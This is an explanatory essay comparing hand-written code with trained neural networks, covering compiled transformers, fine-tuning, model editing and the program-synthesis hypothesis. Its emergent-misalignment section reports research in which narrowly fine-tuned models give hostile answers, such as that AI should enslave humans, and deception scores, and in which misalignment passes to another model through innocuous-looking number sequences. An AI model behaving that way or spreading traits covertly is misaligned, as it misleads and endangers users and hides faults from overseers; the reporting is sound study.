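Most compiled weights are zero. In Loom, 99.9% are, and the rest take only 27 different values because each serves a specific function, such as copying a bit or recognising an instruction. Gradient descent rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero unless engineers force it to. Chawla and Dhiman did this in the second layer of their story network, where each neuron uses at most 500 of its 4,096 inputs. A file of mostly zero weights therefore suggests that a compiler produced it, but doesn't prove it.

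Tracr also stores its variables in separate dimensions, while trained networks often represent more variables than they have dimensions by letting the variables overlap, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues used gradient descent to compress compiled networks into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only one matrix, which mapped between the original residual stream and a smaller one. The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens needed only 6 of its 14 dimensions. When they compressed it to 8, training dropped the inputs that record the letters a, b and c, which don't affect the answer.

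Even the limited training used to compress a sorting program changed how it worked. The compressed network still sorted almost perfectly, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched those of the original network. Tracr had represented each token's target position with a separate dimension for every possible position, whereas the compressed network seemed to use a single number.

Weights set by hand aren't necessarily easy to read either. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) includes a small multiplication network in which an attention head weights the digits of one factor by powers of ten and then multiplies the average by 11,111. The multiplication undoes the averaging, because the powers of ten add up to 11,111 (10,000 + 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1). Without this explanation, the number would be as puzzling as most trained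 weights.

Compiled networks can be exact where trained ones are usually approximate, but only under the conditions their designers assumed. One of Loom's instructions searches memory for a value and returns its address. If the value occurs twice, a conventional search loop would return the first match, but Loom's attention averages the two addresses, and the result may point to neither.

Small changes to the weights can damage a compiled network more than a trained one. Engineers often round a trained model's weights to 8 bits to save memory. When Sah rounded Granite's original weights this way and left the compiled circuits at 32 bits, the model's score on a science benchmark fell from 75.5% to 75.0%. Rounding the circuits to 8 bits turned some very small but essential weights into zero, which caused errors of up to 37.4 in quantities that had to be accurate to within 0.5. Ordinary code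 is similarly fragile, since changing one character can stop a program from working. Designers can build in some tolerance. Loom stores each bit as −1 or +1, and its last layer corrects any value that has drifted by up to 0.1, but this protects the values in its table and not the weights.

### A program, a network or both

A network compiled from RASP is a neural network by any ordinary definition, since it has the same architecture as a trained transformer and runs on the same software. It is also a hand-written program in compiled form, like a binary. A person wrote the logic, and anyone with the RASP source can read it, change it and recompile it. It is not a trained network. Sah's models and LM² do not fit this description, because they combine compiled and trained weights in one file, and in LM² the compiled part also came from training.

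The same program can also be turned into many different sets of weights. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. They turned each program into 100 networks that use the same method but have different weights and architectures. Each program is related to its 100 networks roughly as mergesort is to the students' different versions of it.

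So being stored as weights does not distinguish a trained network from a hand-written program. But these constructions, like the proofs of Turing completeness, show only what weights can hold, not what training produces. To test what training produces, Weiss and colleagues trained transformers on eight small tasks, using the sizes that RASP predicted. The best network for each task was between 96% and 100% accurate, but its attention fully matched the RASP solution in only one task, counting tokens with a start marker. For sorting, networks with one layer fewer than the RASP program needed did just as well. They appeared to count how often each token occurred and write out the sorted list from the counts, which worked only because the set of possible tokens was small.

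Training can be steered towards the hand-written solution. When Weiss and colleagues also penalised networks for attending to different positions from the RASP program, the networks learned to imitate its attention patterns on three of the harder tasks, with over 99% accuracy. But this requires someone to write the program first. They do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, since nobody knows how to write one in any programming language.

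## Writing code compared with training weights

Companies can train a language model without knowing how to write one by hand, because training requires only examples and a measure of error. But the resulting model is harder to correct or extend than a hand-written program.

### From a requirement to a working program

A staircase light with a switch at each end follows exclusive-or if it should be on when the two switches are in different positions. A programmer first chooses how to represent this, for example by using 0 and 1 for the switch positions and a result of 1 for "on", and then writes `int(x != y)`. Each part has a purpose, with `!=` expressing the rule and `int` converting Python's True or False into 1 or 0. Four tests cover all possible inputs. If the owner later wants the light to come on during a fire alarm as well, the programmer changes the line to `int(x != y or alarm)`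 and adds tests for the alarm.

An engineer who trains a network for the same light begins with an architecture, such as that of the exclusive-or network. The data are the four inputs with their correct outputs, and the error measure could be the squared difference between the network's output and the correct one. The engineer then gives the weights random starting values, runs gradient descent and evaluates the result, without having to work out how to tell whether two switches differ. In most projects, the engineer evaluates the network on examples kept out of training, because a network can do well on its training examples but badly on new ones.

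Suppose that training has almost finished. Eight of the nine numbers are correct and stay fixed, but v, the weight on h2, is −1.5 instead of −2. One step of gradient descent on the input (1,1) then goes like this:

1. The hidden units are h1 = 2 and h2 = 1, so the output is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. The target is 0.
2. The error measure here is half the squared difference, ½ · 0.5² = 0.125. The half is there only to simplify the slope.
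3. The slope of the error with respect to v, called the gradient, is (output − target) · h2 = 0.5 · 1 = 0.5.
4. The learning rate, which the engineer chose, is 0.5. The new weight is −1.5 − 0.5 · 0.5 = −1.75.
5. The output is now 2 − 1.75 = 0.25, and the error has fallen to a quarter of what it was.

This arithmetic doesn't refer to switches or to the idea of being different. The network's purpose affects it only through the target. If someone had mislabelled the example and given (1,1) a target of 1, the same formula would have moved v to −1.25, away from the correct value.

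### Where people's intentions end up

Programmers express their intentions in the lines they write by hand, and in the names, comments, tests and commit messages. Real code is often less clear than this, because programmers copy lines they don't fully understand and comments go out of date. Still, it makes sense to ask what a given line is for, and usually someone once had an answer.

People express their intentions for a trained network in the training script, the data and the error measure, and these can be short and clear. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights, and an engineer cannot tell from the script what any particular one contributes. Repeating the calculation above shows how v came to be −1.75, but not what purpose it serves. A person can work out that purpose in a network this small, but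 doing the same for millions of weights is a research problem.

People make many decisions both when writing code and when training a network. An engineer who wants a cat recogniser to work at night can add photographs taken in the dark, which is as deliberate as adding a condition to a program. But gradient descent determines how the photographs affect each weight, and the engineer normally tests the network to find out whether the change worked.

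### Patching code and fine-tuning a network

A patch usually changes a few particular lines in particular files. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, but *Beyond Crash-to-Patch* (2026) reports that fixes for data races, which are comparatively large, modify a median of 17 lines. A data race is a bug in which two parts of a program use the same memory at the same time without coordination.

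The usual way to change a trained network is fine-tuning, which means running gradient descent again on new examples. The step above behaved like a patch because only v could move, and v affects only the output for (1,1). Normally all the weights can move. The last column of this table gives the outputs after one step on (1,1) in which all nine numbers change, with a smaller learning rate of 0.05:

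| Input | Target | Before | After changing v alone | After changing all nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.025 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.763 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.763 |
| (1,1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.107 |

The output for (1,1) improves more than before, but the other three outputs, which were correct, get worse. Including those three inputs in the training data would not have prevented this on the first step, because their error was zero, so they had no effect on the gradient. On the next step their error would no longer be zero, and they would begin to counteract the change to the weights, which inputs missing from the fine-tuning data never do.

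### Emergent misalignment

In large models, the side effects can reach subjects that seem unrelated to the new examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw that was not pointed out. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions that were not about code, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it did so 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

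In their control experiments, fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, say for teaching. The two insecure datasets contained the same flawed answers, so the request changed what the model learned about unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intent matters more than the code itself.

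*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* offers a reason why bad behavior learned on a narrow task spreads to other tasks. A model can learn to behave badly on the narrow task alone, but behaving badly everywhere is a more stable and efficient solution. The paper also cites a survey in which experts had failed to predict this effect.

A fault in a trained model may not be visible in its training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any sequence containing a number with unpleasant associations, such as 666, but training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A person reviewing those sequences would have found only ordinary numbers, whereas a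 person reviewing a code patch can at least read the lines that cause a problem.

The effect is much more common with some models and datasets than with others. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 narrow datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour unrelated to the subject of the training data. Their score is (r′ − r)/(1 − r), where r is the rate of misbehaviour before fine-tuning and r′ is the rate afterwards. A rise from 20% to 60% scores 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, the scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero.

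The two newest models had the lowest scores, whereas Betley and colleagues saw an increase from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1. One of them, Gemma-4-31B, averaged only 0.079 but still scored 0.425 for deception. The other, Qwen3.8-27B, may have been stable because the fine-tuning method changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Part of Ministral-3-14B's high score may reflect a loss of competence, since it lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

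Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *An Emergent Mirage*, they reproduced emergent misalignment but found it very sensitive to superficial features of the data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little further training quickly reversed the damage, but most of that recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers. Their results cast doubt on how robust the phenomenon is, but they hardly make fine-tuning look more like patching code, because an engineer has even less control over a change if its effects depend on details such as the length of the examples.

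### Editing a single fact

Some researchers have tried to develop something closer to a software patch for neural networks. Their methods, called model editing, aim to change one fact in a trained model without affecting anything else. For example, if a model names the wrong husband for the photographer Grete Stern, an edit might correct its answer to Horacio Coppola. Some methods first locate the weights that seem to store the fact and then change only those.

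Earlier tests had put the success rate of model-editing methods at about 96%. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that much of this came from how the tests worked. As the edited model answered, the test software fed it the correct words so far, so one mistake could not lead to another. The software also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one, which hid any later errors. Yang and colleagues let Llama-2-7b-chat answer normally, using questions it had got wrong before editing. Six methods then succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, ranging from 1.2% to 61.1%.

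A single edit had only minor side effects on unrelated questions, so editing can be local in a way that fine-tuning often isn't. But edits accumulate, as patches do in any long-lived program, and after 1,000 edits in a row, average success fell to about 10%. Repeated edits can also damage a model's general abilities. *ManiEdit* (2026) found that two existing methods reduced a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to almost zero accuracy on three language tasks after 100 edits.

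*ManiEdit* introduces a newer method that kept accuracy within one or two percentage points of the original after 500 edits. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found no observable loss of general ability in its edited models, which fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. So the collapse is probably a weakness of particular methods rather than inevitable for any network. Even so, software often goes through many more than 500 edits.

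### Regressions in large codebases

Patches also have side effects, such as regressions, which are bugs in something that used to work. Su, Pradel and Chen (2026), in *RippleGUItester*, examined 97,347 changes to the Firefox browser between May 2019 and January 2025 and found that 11,910 of them, or 12.2%, introduced new bugs. These bugs had got past automated tests and code review. The true figure is probably higher because some bugs have not been found or have not been traced to the change that caused them.

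A code change can have effects in places the developer had no reason to check. One Firefox patch restored a missing scrollbar on the Settings page but made the search box on that page move whenever a search found nothing. Another corrected the address of the Passwords page when people opened it from the main menu, but made the page open in the wrong window when they came from a pop-up.

The 12.2% for Firefox is not comparable with the 20% that Betley and colleagues measured, since the first is a share of changes and the second is a share of answers to questions chosen to reveal bad behaviour. But the Firefox figure is high enough to show that patches, like training, can't be assumed safe, since a small edit to a program's text does not guarantee a small change in what the program does.

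The clearer difference is that side effects are easier to repair in code. Firefox's records connect many new bugs to the patches that introduced them, so a developer can read the few lines involved, keep the scrollbar and repair the search box. Betley and colleagues could trace their problem to a dataset, but they had no obvious group of altered weights to repair. An engineer can restore a saved copy of the old weights, just as a developer can undo a patch. Removing the side effect while keeping the useful changes from fine-tuning is much harder, and normally means changing the data and training again.

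### Explicit code without a human author

Until recently, people wrote explicit code and gradient descent set the weights, but this is no longer true in general. Anthropic stated in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). Engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing it line by line. The filing doesn't define "contribution", which might mean lines or whole sets of changes, and doesn't give the share of code that goes into use without human editing. Even with these gaps, a great deal of explicit code clearly now has no human author.

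When an engineer asks a model to write code, the engineer's requirement is in the request, and the code may contain lines whose purpose no person has considered. In that respect the engineer is like someone who supplies training data and evaluates the outcome. Yet the product is still code with conditions, loops and names that other people can read and patch.

AI-written code also seems to be about as good a basis for later work as human code, provided it is correct. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten AI coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of 140 real software projects. Each request began in a fresh conversation, so the agent could not remember why it had written the existing code. In one comparison, agents built on either their own earlier code or the human developers' code, both of which had passed hidden tests. Claude Opus 5.5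 completed the next request 95.9% of the time on its own code and 96.5% of the time on the human code. The gap was less than four percentage points for every model in the comparison.

Agents did much worse when nobody checked their work along the way. In 23% to 43% of attempts, depending on the model, a later request broke a test that had passed before, and on average, only 51% of chains ended with a fully working program. Telling the agents only that verification had failed after each failed request, and giving them one chance to repair the code, raised the share of completed chains to 59%. The agents also rarely noticed mistakes by reading code. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models whether a finished implementation was correct, the models were right 53% of the time.

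Another benchmark, *TensorBench* (2026), measured how often an agent's patch broke at least one existing test. The rate was 16.1% for Claude 4.7, 27.1% for Claude 4.6 and 23.6% for Codex 5.5. These figures describe patches before review, whereas the Firefox bugs had already passed it. The failures are ordinary regressions, though, and a failing test shows which behaviour broke. Even without a human author, explicit code still does not behave like a trained network when someone changes it.

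### Compiling a description into weights

With Program-as-Weights (PAW), a developer writes a description in plain language, as they might for a coding agent, but receives a file of weights instead of code. Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues built PAW for tasks that people find easy but can't reduce to exact rules (*Program-as-Weights*, 2026). One example is watching a computer's log and raising an alert only for lines that matter. The description for this task specifies a one-word output, ALERT or QUIET, and includes a few examples, such as an error report that should produce ALERT and a routine progress line that should produce QUIET.

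The system has a compiler and an interpreter. The compiler consists of two language models with 4 billion weights each. The first rewrites the description more clearly and adds examples of inputs and outputs. The second reads both versions and produces a LoRA adapter with about 38.5 million additional weights. It does this in a single forward pass by computing how to mix 64 ready-made components for each type of weight matrix in the interpreter.

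The interpreter is a much smaller language model with 0.6 billion weights, which never change. To run the log program, the software attaches the adapter to the interpreter and puts the rewritten description in front of a log line, and the interpreter generates an answer. The same interpreter can run any number of PAW programs, each with its own adapter. An adapter is about 23 MB, and the developer can use it offline after downloading it.

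The PAW compiler is a neural network trained on 10 million examples that GPT-5.2 generated, each with a description, an input and a correct output. During training, the compiler produced an adapter, the interpreter used it to answer, and gradient descent adjusted the compiler to reduce the error. When a developer compiles a new program, the trained compiler outputs the program's weights without further gradient descent, so no person chooses the weights and no training run fits them to the task.

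On unseen tasks from the same collection, PAW gave exactly the expected answer 73.78% of the time. Qwen3-32B, which has more than 50 times as many weights as the interpreter, scored 68.70% when it received the description as a prompt. The interpreter without an adapter scored 9.84%. PAW had an advantage on these tasks because its compiler had trained on millions of similar descriptions. On 1,618 descriptions that users of a public demo had submitted, the two were about equal, with 50.68% for PAW and 51.85% for Qwen3-32B. Exact matching undercounts correct answers because it rejects those in a different format. When Zhang and colleagues checked 100 of PAW's answers to these users' tasks by hand, they judged 65 correct, although only 48 matched exactly.

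PAW was also compared with Python programs that a language model had written for 100 of the test descriptions, using four examples for each. For 33 descriptions the Python program failed all four examples, and on those 132 examples PAW was right 63.6% of the time. Urgent messages, for example, are hard to identify with code. The generated programs searched for words such as "today" and "immediately", but an advertisement may say that a sale ends today, and an urgent message about a file that won't compile just before a deadline may contain none of those words.

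Choosing only the tasks where Python failed favours PAW. For 30 other descriptions, the Python program got all four examples right, while PAW scored 80.8%. Explicit code was clearly better where rules were enough. Over all 400 examples, Python solved 207 and PAW solved 286.

Zhang and colleagues call PAW programs "objects of the same kind as Python modules". A PAW program has a name and a version, and other software can call it like any function. The word "compiler" fits PAW less well, because PAW starts from an informal description and is often wrong. An ordinary compiler preserves what a program computes, as does Tracr when it turns RASP into weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the adapter is opaque, like a compiled binary, and that people can inspect only the rewritten description.

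A developer can still correct a PAW program by editing text. If the log program misses an unusual kind of error, the developer can add an example to the description and compile again, which took 2.33 seconds on the researchers' server. The edit is as small as a patch to hand-written code, but the compiler then computes a new mixture for every layer of the interpreter, so the edit may also change how the program handles other log lines.

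## Whether gradient descent searches a space of programs

Karpathy's 2017 essay described training as a search through program space. In January 2026 the researcher Zach Furman defended the more specific hypothesis that deep learning works because gradient descent finds simple algorithms built from parts. Furman reports that many researchers at AI companies already hold some form of this view. If the hypothesis is right, training is another way of writing programs, though in a form that people mostly cannot read yet.

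### Simplicity and parts

The hypothesis's idea of simplicity comes from Ray Solomonoff, who described an ideal method of prediction in the 1960s. The method weights every program that could have produced the data so far, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. A 20-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 30-bit one. The length of the shortest program that produces some data is the data's Kolmogorov complexity. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 have very low complexity, because a short loop can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of flips.

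In the long run, Solomonoff's method predicts about as well as any computable method, but no computer can carry it out exactly. Furman suggests that gradient descent gets similar results with less computation, in a way that nobody fully understands.

Furman counts something as a program if it combines simple pieces that each act on only a few inputs. A logic gate takes two or three bits, for example, and a Turing machine reads one square of its tape at a time. Without the limit on inputs, a single piece could be a lookup table that lists every answer.

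Every forward pass consists of small operations, so the hypothesis would be trivial if it were only about the architecture. Furman claims that training creates further structure inside the architecture, much as an engineer can configure a general-purpose grid of logic gates into a particular circuit. This makes the definition hard to apply, because a single unit in a large network may take thousands of inputs, so the pieces of any program the network contains are probably not the units.

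The direct evidence comes from networks that researchers have reverse-engineered, such as a small transformer that does modular addition with trigonometry and an image classifier that detects cars by combining detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. Furman concedes that such clean results are rare and relies on indirect arguments for the general case.

### Approximation and generalization

One of these arguments is about how networks can work with so few weights. A network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function if it has enough units, but the number it needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. A 1989 theorem shows that any continuous method that can approximate all functions of smoothness r, with d inputs and an error of at most ε, needs at least roughly ε^(−d/r) adjustable numbers. For an error of 0.1 and a smoothness of 2, that is about 10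 numbers for two inputs and 10 billion for twenty. Networks that classify images have thousands or millions of inputs, yet they work well. The functions they learn must therefore be unusual in some way, and Furman proposes that these functions break down into steps.

Parity shows how much smaller a network can be than a lookup table. A table for the parity of 100 bits needs 2¹⁰⁰ rows, or about 10³⁰. A chain of 99 exclusive-ors gives the same answers, and a network can compute each exclusive-or with two hidden units, so the whole chain needs only 198. In general, if a logical circuit of moderate size can compute a function, a network of moderate size can too, though gradient descent still has to find the right weights.

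The other argument concerns generalization, the ability to do well on new examples. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs, then trained the same architecture again with random labels. It fitted the training examples almost perfectly both times. So the network could have memorized the real labels too, but what it learned from them also worked on new photographs. Furman's explanation is that a fairly short program can produce the real labels, while only a long table can produce the random ones, and that training favours the short program when there is one. The same tendency might explain why larger networks usually generalize better, although classical statistics suggested that they would memorize more.

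### Curve fitting and the meaning of "synthesis"

On the rival view, a network is just a very flexible curve. Gradient descent bends the curve until it passes close to the training examples, and the weights need not mean anything.

This view can also explain the experiment with random labels, if training tends to produce smooth curves rather than jagged ones. Similar photographs usually have the same real label, so a smooth curve fits them, but random labels require a jagged one. Success on new photographs of the same kind therefore does little to decide between the two views. Inputs far from the training examples are a better test. A general algorithm for addition works on large numbers even if the training examples contained only small ones, while a fitted curve is often inaccurate outside the range of its data.

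Most networks look messy inside, which seems to favour the view that training fits a curve rather than finding a program. In response, Furman cites a 2017 experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor running video games. They found the transistors that each game depended on, but this did not explain how the chip worked, although it was certainly running programs. Failing to find a program inside a network is therefore weak evidence that there isn't one. But Furman could give the same answer however messy networks turned out to be, so supporters of the program hypothesis also need a way to recognise a program in the weights.

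Furman called deep learning a form of program synthesis, and a critic with a doctorate from a program-synthesis laboratory objected to the term. In computer science, it usually refers to practical techniques for generating programs from specifications, examples or existing code. One of the first techniques students learn is to try all possible programs one after another, whereas Furman had chosen the word "synthesis" partly to suggest that gradient descent builds up a solution gradually. The critic recommended "program induction", the established term in machine learning for learning programs from data. Furman replied that "induction" suggests predicting sequences and does not extend naturally to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

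The critic also found the claim trivial, because every program computes a function and so searching for a program is a kind of curve fitting. Furman answered that the claim is the converse, that curve fitting by deep learning is a search for programs. Fitting a polynomial means searching a narrow family of functions that a person chose in advance. According to the hypothesis, deep learning searches a family that contains nearly every efficient algorithm, and it favours the simple ones even though the error measure has no term for simplicity.

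The critic had little left to disagree with after reading "synthesis" as something like Solomonoff's method, and wondered who would deny the claim. The critic expected networks to find fairly simple solutions, though not the simplest, with many fragile connections between their parts. Even so, Furman admits that nobody has defined what a program is in a space of weights or explained why gradient descent would find a short one.

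### Programs have no slope

Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and the text of a program has none. Changing `x != y` to `x == y` reverses every result, and no expression lies halfway between them.

A program that is almost right may also score no better than guessing. Suppose the task is to compute the parity of three bits. A program that computes the parity of only the first two is one step from the solution, but it is wrong whenever the third bit is 1, which is half the time if all inputs are equally likely.

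Weights do give gradient descent a slope to follow, but they blur the boundaries between programs. As the output weight v in the exclusive-or network moves from −2 to −1, the output for (1,1) rises steadily from 0 to 1, and exclusive-or turns into "or" with no natural point where one program ends and the other begins. Rounding the outputs would create a boundary, but it would separate functions, not algorithms. Furman wants to count a network that has memorized a table and a network that calculates as different programs, even though they can compute the same function.

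Furman sees a clue in weights that have no effect. If v is 0, the hidden unit h2 contributes nothing to the output, whatever the values of the three numbers that feed into it, so the network behaves like a smaller one. A continuous space of weights can therefore contain places where part of the network effectively appears or disappears. Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies how such places affect learning.

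### Turing machines that misread their instructions

*Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani 2026, first released in 2025) applies this theory to programs in the ordinary sense. Furman credits Murfet and his students with some of the ideas behind the hypothesis, so the paper is not independent support for it. But the paper does give an exact account of how a smooth space can contain programs.

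A Turing machine's program is a table that gives, for each combination of tape symbol and machine state, the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. A universal machine imitates another machine by reading its table, and Murfet and Troiani allow it to make random mistakes as it reads. For example, it might read an "accept" entry as "reject" with probability w, independently each time it consults the entry. They call a table with such probabilities a noisy code. When every probability is 0 or 1, the noisy code is an ordinary program. Between those values, the chance of a wrong answer changes smoothly, so the ordinary programs become the corners of a continuous space.

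The error measure, H, is the squared probability of a wrong answer on each input, averaged over the inputs. Near a correct program, H stays within constant factors of the error measure that statisticians would normally use. A program that is always right has H = 0 and is also a critical point, meaning that the slope of H there is zero in every direction. For example, if a small w makes the probability of a wrong answer 3w, then H is 9w² and its slope is 18w, which is zero at w = 0.

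Since all correct programs have the same height and slope, any differences between them have to show up in how the surface curves. Murfet and Troiani describe the curvature with influence functions. The influence function gᵢ(x) is the rate at which the chance of a wrong answer on input x rises as misreading i becomes possible. It is always a whole number, because it counts the points in the computation where a single misreading of that type would spoil the answer. For two misreadings i and j, with probabilities wᵢ and wⱼ, the formula is:

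½ · ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = E[gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x)]

The left side is half the second derivative of H at the program, and E is the average over inputs. To derive the formula, we start with the chance of a wrong answer on x, which is about g₁w₁ + g₂w₂ when both misreadings are rare. Its square contains the term 2g₁g₂w₁w₂, and differentiating once with respect to w₁ and once with respect to w₂ leaves 2g₁g₂. Averaging over inputs and halving gives the right side.

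### The same outputs with different curvature

The surface can curve differently around two programs with identical outputs, because the curvature depends on what would happen if the machine misread something. Suppose one program sorts its inputs into two groups and handles each group with separate rows of its table. A misreading in one group's rows cannot affect the other group, so for any input at least one of the two influence functions is zero, which makes the average of their product zero. Another program might send every input through the same rows. Two misreadings could then spoil the same answers, which would make the average positive.

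Error correction makes a larger difference. If a program reads an entry once and gets it wrong with probability w, H is w². If it reads the entry three times and takes a majority vote, it goes wrong only when at least two readings are wrong. The probability of that is about 3w², so H is about 9w⁴. H then stays below 1/10,000 until w reaches about 0.058, compared with 0.01 for a single reading. Both programs fit the data perfectly, but Bayesian inference, which spreads belief over all the noisy codes and updates it as data arrive, would increasingly favour the program with the vote. Murfet and Troiani prove a general version of this only for selected misreadings, because nothing can correct a mistake in the machine's last step.

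Different algorithms do not always differ in this way. Murfet and Troiani compare two machines that accept a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. One is a natural design, and the other came from an automated search and moves around the tape differently. They ran each machine for two steps on the strings A, B, AB, BA, AA and BB, and measured the influence of one error, in which the machine reads an A but fails to switch to "accept". For both machines, the influence was 1 on BA, where the machine reads the A on the last step, and 0 on the other five strings. The average squared influence was therefore 1/6 for both.

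The natural design has 30 possible misreadings, and 24 of them never changed an answer on their own in this test. For example, once the machine has found an A, what it writes on the tape no longer matters. Some of these 24 can still cause a wrong answer in combination.

The paper shows how a smooth surface can reflect the inner structure of a program, which is part of what the hypothesis lacks. But it shows this for Turing machines and Bayesian inference, not for neural networks and gradient descent. Bayesian inference considers the whole space, whereas gradient descent follows a single path and may never reach the region to which Bayesian inference gives the most weight. The shape of the surface also depends on which universal machine reads the table and for how many steps.

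### Small weights and short programs

It is also unclear why training would prefer short programs. One possible reason is weight decay, a common technique that shrinks every weight a little at each training step. Networks trained with it usually do better on new data. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for one kind of network, keeping the weights small is closely related to keeping the program short.

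The network is a looped transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly until it halts. Its weights have constant precision, so each is a multiple of some fixed step δ, such as 0.01. The size of the weights is the sum of their squares divided by δ², so the smallest nonzero weight counts as 1. Let N be the smallest size of the weights in any such network that computes a given function, and let K be the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The theorem is that N grows like K/log₂K, with their ratio approaching 1 as K increases. Musat also covers powers other than squares.

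Half of the proof turns a network into a program. The program contains a fixed simulator and a list of the network's nonzero weights. The list has at most N weights, since each adds at least 1 to N. Musat first removes unused units, so each weight's position takes about log₂N bits to record, and the remaining details take only a few bits per weight on average. A network with 1,000 nonzero weights of the smallest size would need about 10 bits for each position, or 10,000 bits, plus the smaller terms. The shortest program for the function cannot be longer than this one, so K is at most about N·log₂N, and N cannot be much smaller than K/log₂K.

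The other half turns a program into a network. Musat stores the program's bits in the positions of the nonzero weights in a large grid of mostly zeros. A grid with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns has about a million positions. Choosing 1,024 of them can record at least 10,240 bits, or 10 bits per nonzero weight, even though those weights all have the same value. A small circuit reads the grid one position at a time, and a fixed part of the network then runs the recovered program, like the interpreters that other researchers have compiled into weights. The fixed part becomes negligible as the program gets longer.

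Convergence to the limit is slow. For a program of a million bits, K/log₂K is about 50,000, but the formulas in the proof give a grid with about 375,000 nonzero weights. The theorem is therefore impractical for estimating a program's length from the size of a network's weights.

It also applies only to looped networks that can use as much memory as they need. It does not cover a standard transformer with a fixed number of layers, at least for a single forward pass. Constant precision is essential too, because a single weight with unlimited precision could store an unlimited amount of information.

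Most importantly for the hypothesis, the theorem describes the smallest possible network, the global optimum, rather than the network that training finds. Weight decay pushes towards small weights, but gradient descent can settle far from the minimum. No training method that always finishes could find the minimum for every function, because such a method could be used to compute a rising lower bound on Kolmogorov complexity, which has been proved impossible.

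Musat also asked whether choosing small weights at random would favour short programs as Solomonoff's method does, and got a partly negative result. If the weights are independent, then as the network grows, either almost no networks have small weights overall, or almost all of them never produce any output. So the theorem shows where a preference for short programs could come from, but not that ordinary training has one.

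### Brittle code and smooth networks

Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, found that a surprisingly large share of random edits to code do no visible harm. This counts against the belief that code is brittle and networks are forgiving, which is how people often simplify the contrast between discrete programs and smooth networks.

They took 22 programs, including 14 in real-world use, and made one random edit at a time, deleting a statement, copying one to another place, or swapping two. They made similar edits to the assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces. On average, 36.8% of the edited versions still passed all their tests, and the rate was at least 21.2% for every program. They edited only code that the tests ran, because edits elsewhere would have inflated these figures. They also counted edits that produced the same compiled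 program as one edit.

Weak tests seem to explain some of the result and could still explain much of it. Large real-world programs, whose tests ran less than half of their code on average, tolerated 43.7% of edits. Four small sorting programs, whose tests ran every instruction, tolerated 26.7%. Schulte and colleagues then examined by hand 35 harmless edits to one of the sorting programs, a bubble sort. All 35 versions still sorted correctly. Twelve printed different spacing, ten changed internal values that did not affect the result, and six did unnecessary extra work. The other seven included a redundant condition and a lost optimization.

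Harmless edits can also accumulate. Starting from a sorting program of 175 assembly instructions, the researchers kept adding random edits and discarded any version that failed a test. They eventually had working versions 250 edits away from the original. *A Journey Among Java Neutral Program Variants* (2019) reached the same general conclusion for Java programs and cites other work that confirmed it. Its edited programs could go through different steps and still pass the tests.

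These figures depend on the type of edit. Moving whole statements is less disruptive than changing characters at random, which would often produce code that does not compile. Nearly two thirds of the edits still broke something, so programmers are right to be careful.

Tolerance of this kind is also different from the smoothness that gradient descent needs. An edit that changes nothing doesn't indicate which edit to try next, and a failed test often gives little more information. A search can move between working versions of a program, as this one did for 250 steps, but it has no slope to follow. The harmless misreadings in Murfet and Troiani's machine likewise correspond to directions in which the surface is flat to second order.

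Networks do have slopes, and they often still work after small changes to their weights, as Granite did when Sah rounded its original weights. But researchers have known since 2013 that a tiny change to an input image can make a network give a completely different answer. In the best-known example, from 2014, Ian Goodfellow and colleagues changed a photograph of a panda too slightly for people to notice, and a network classified it as a gibbon.

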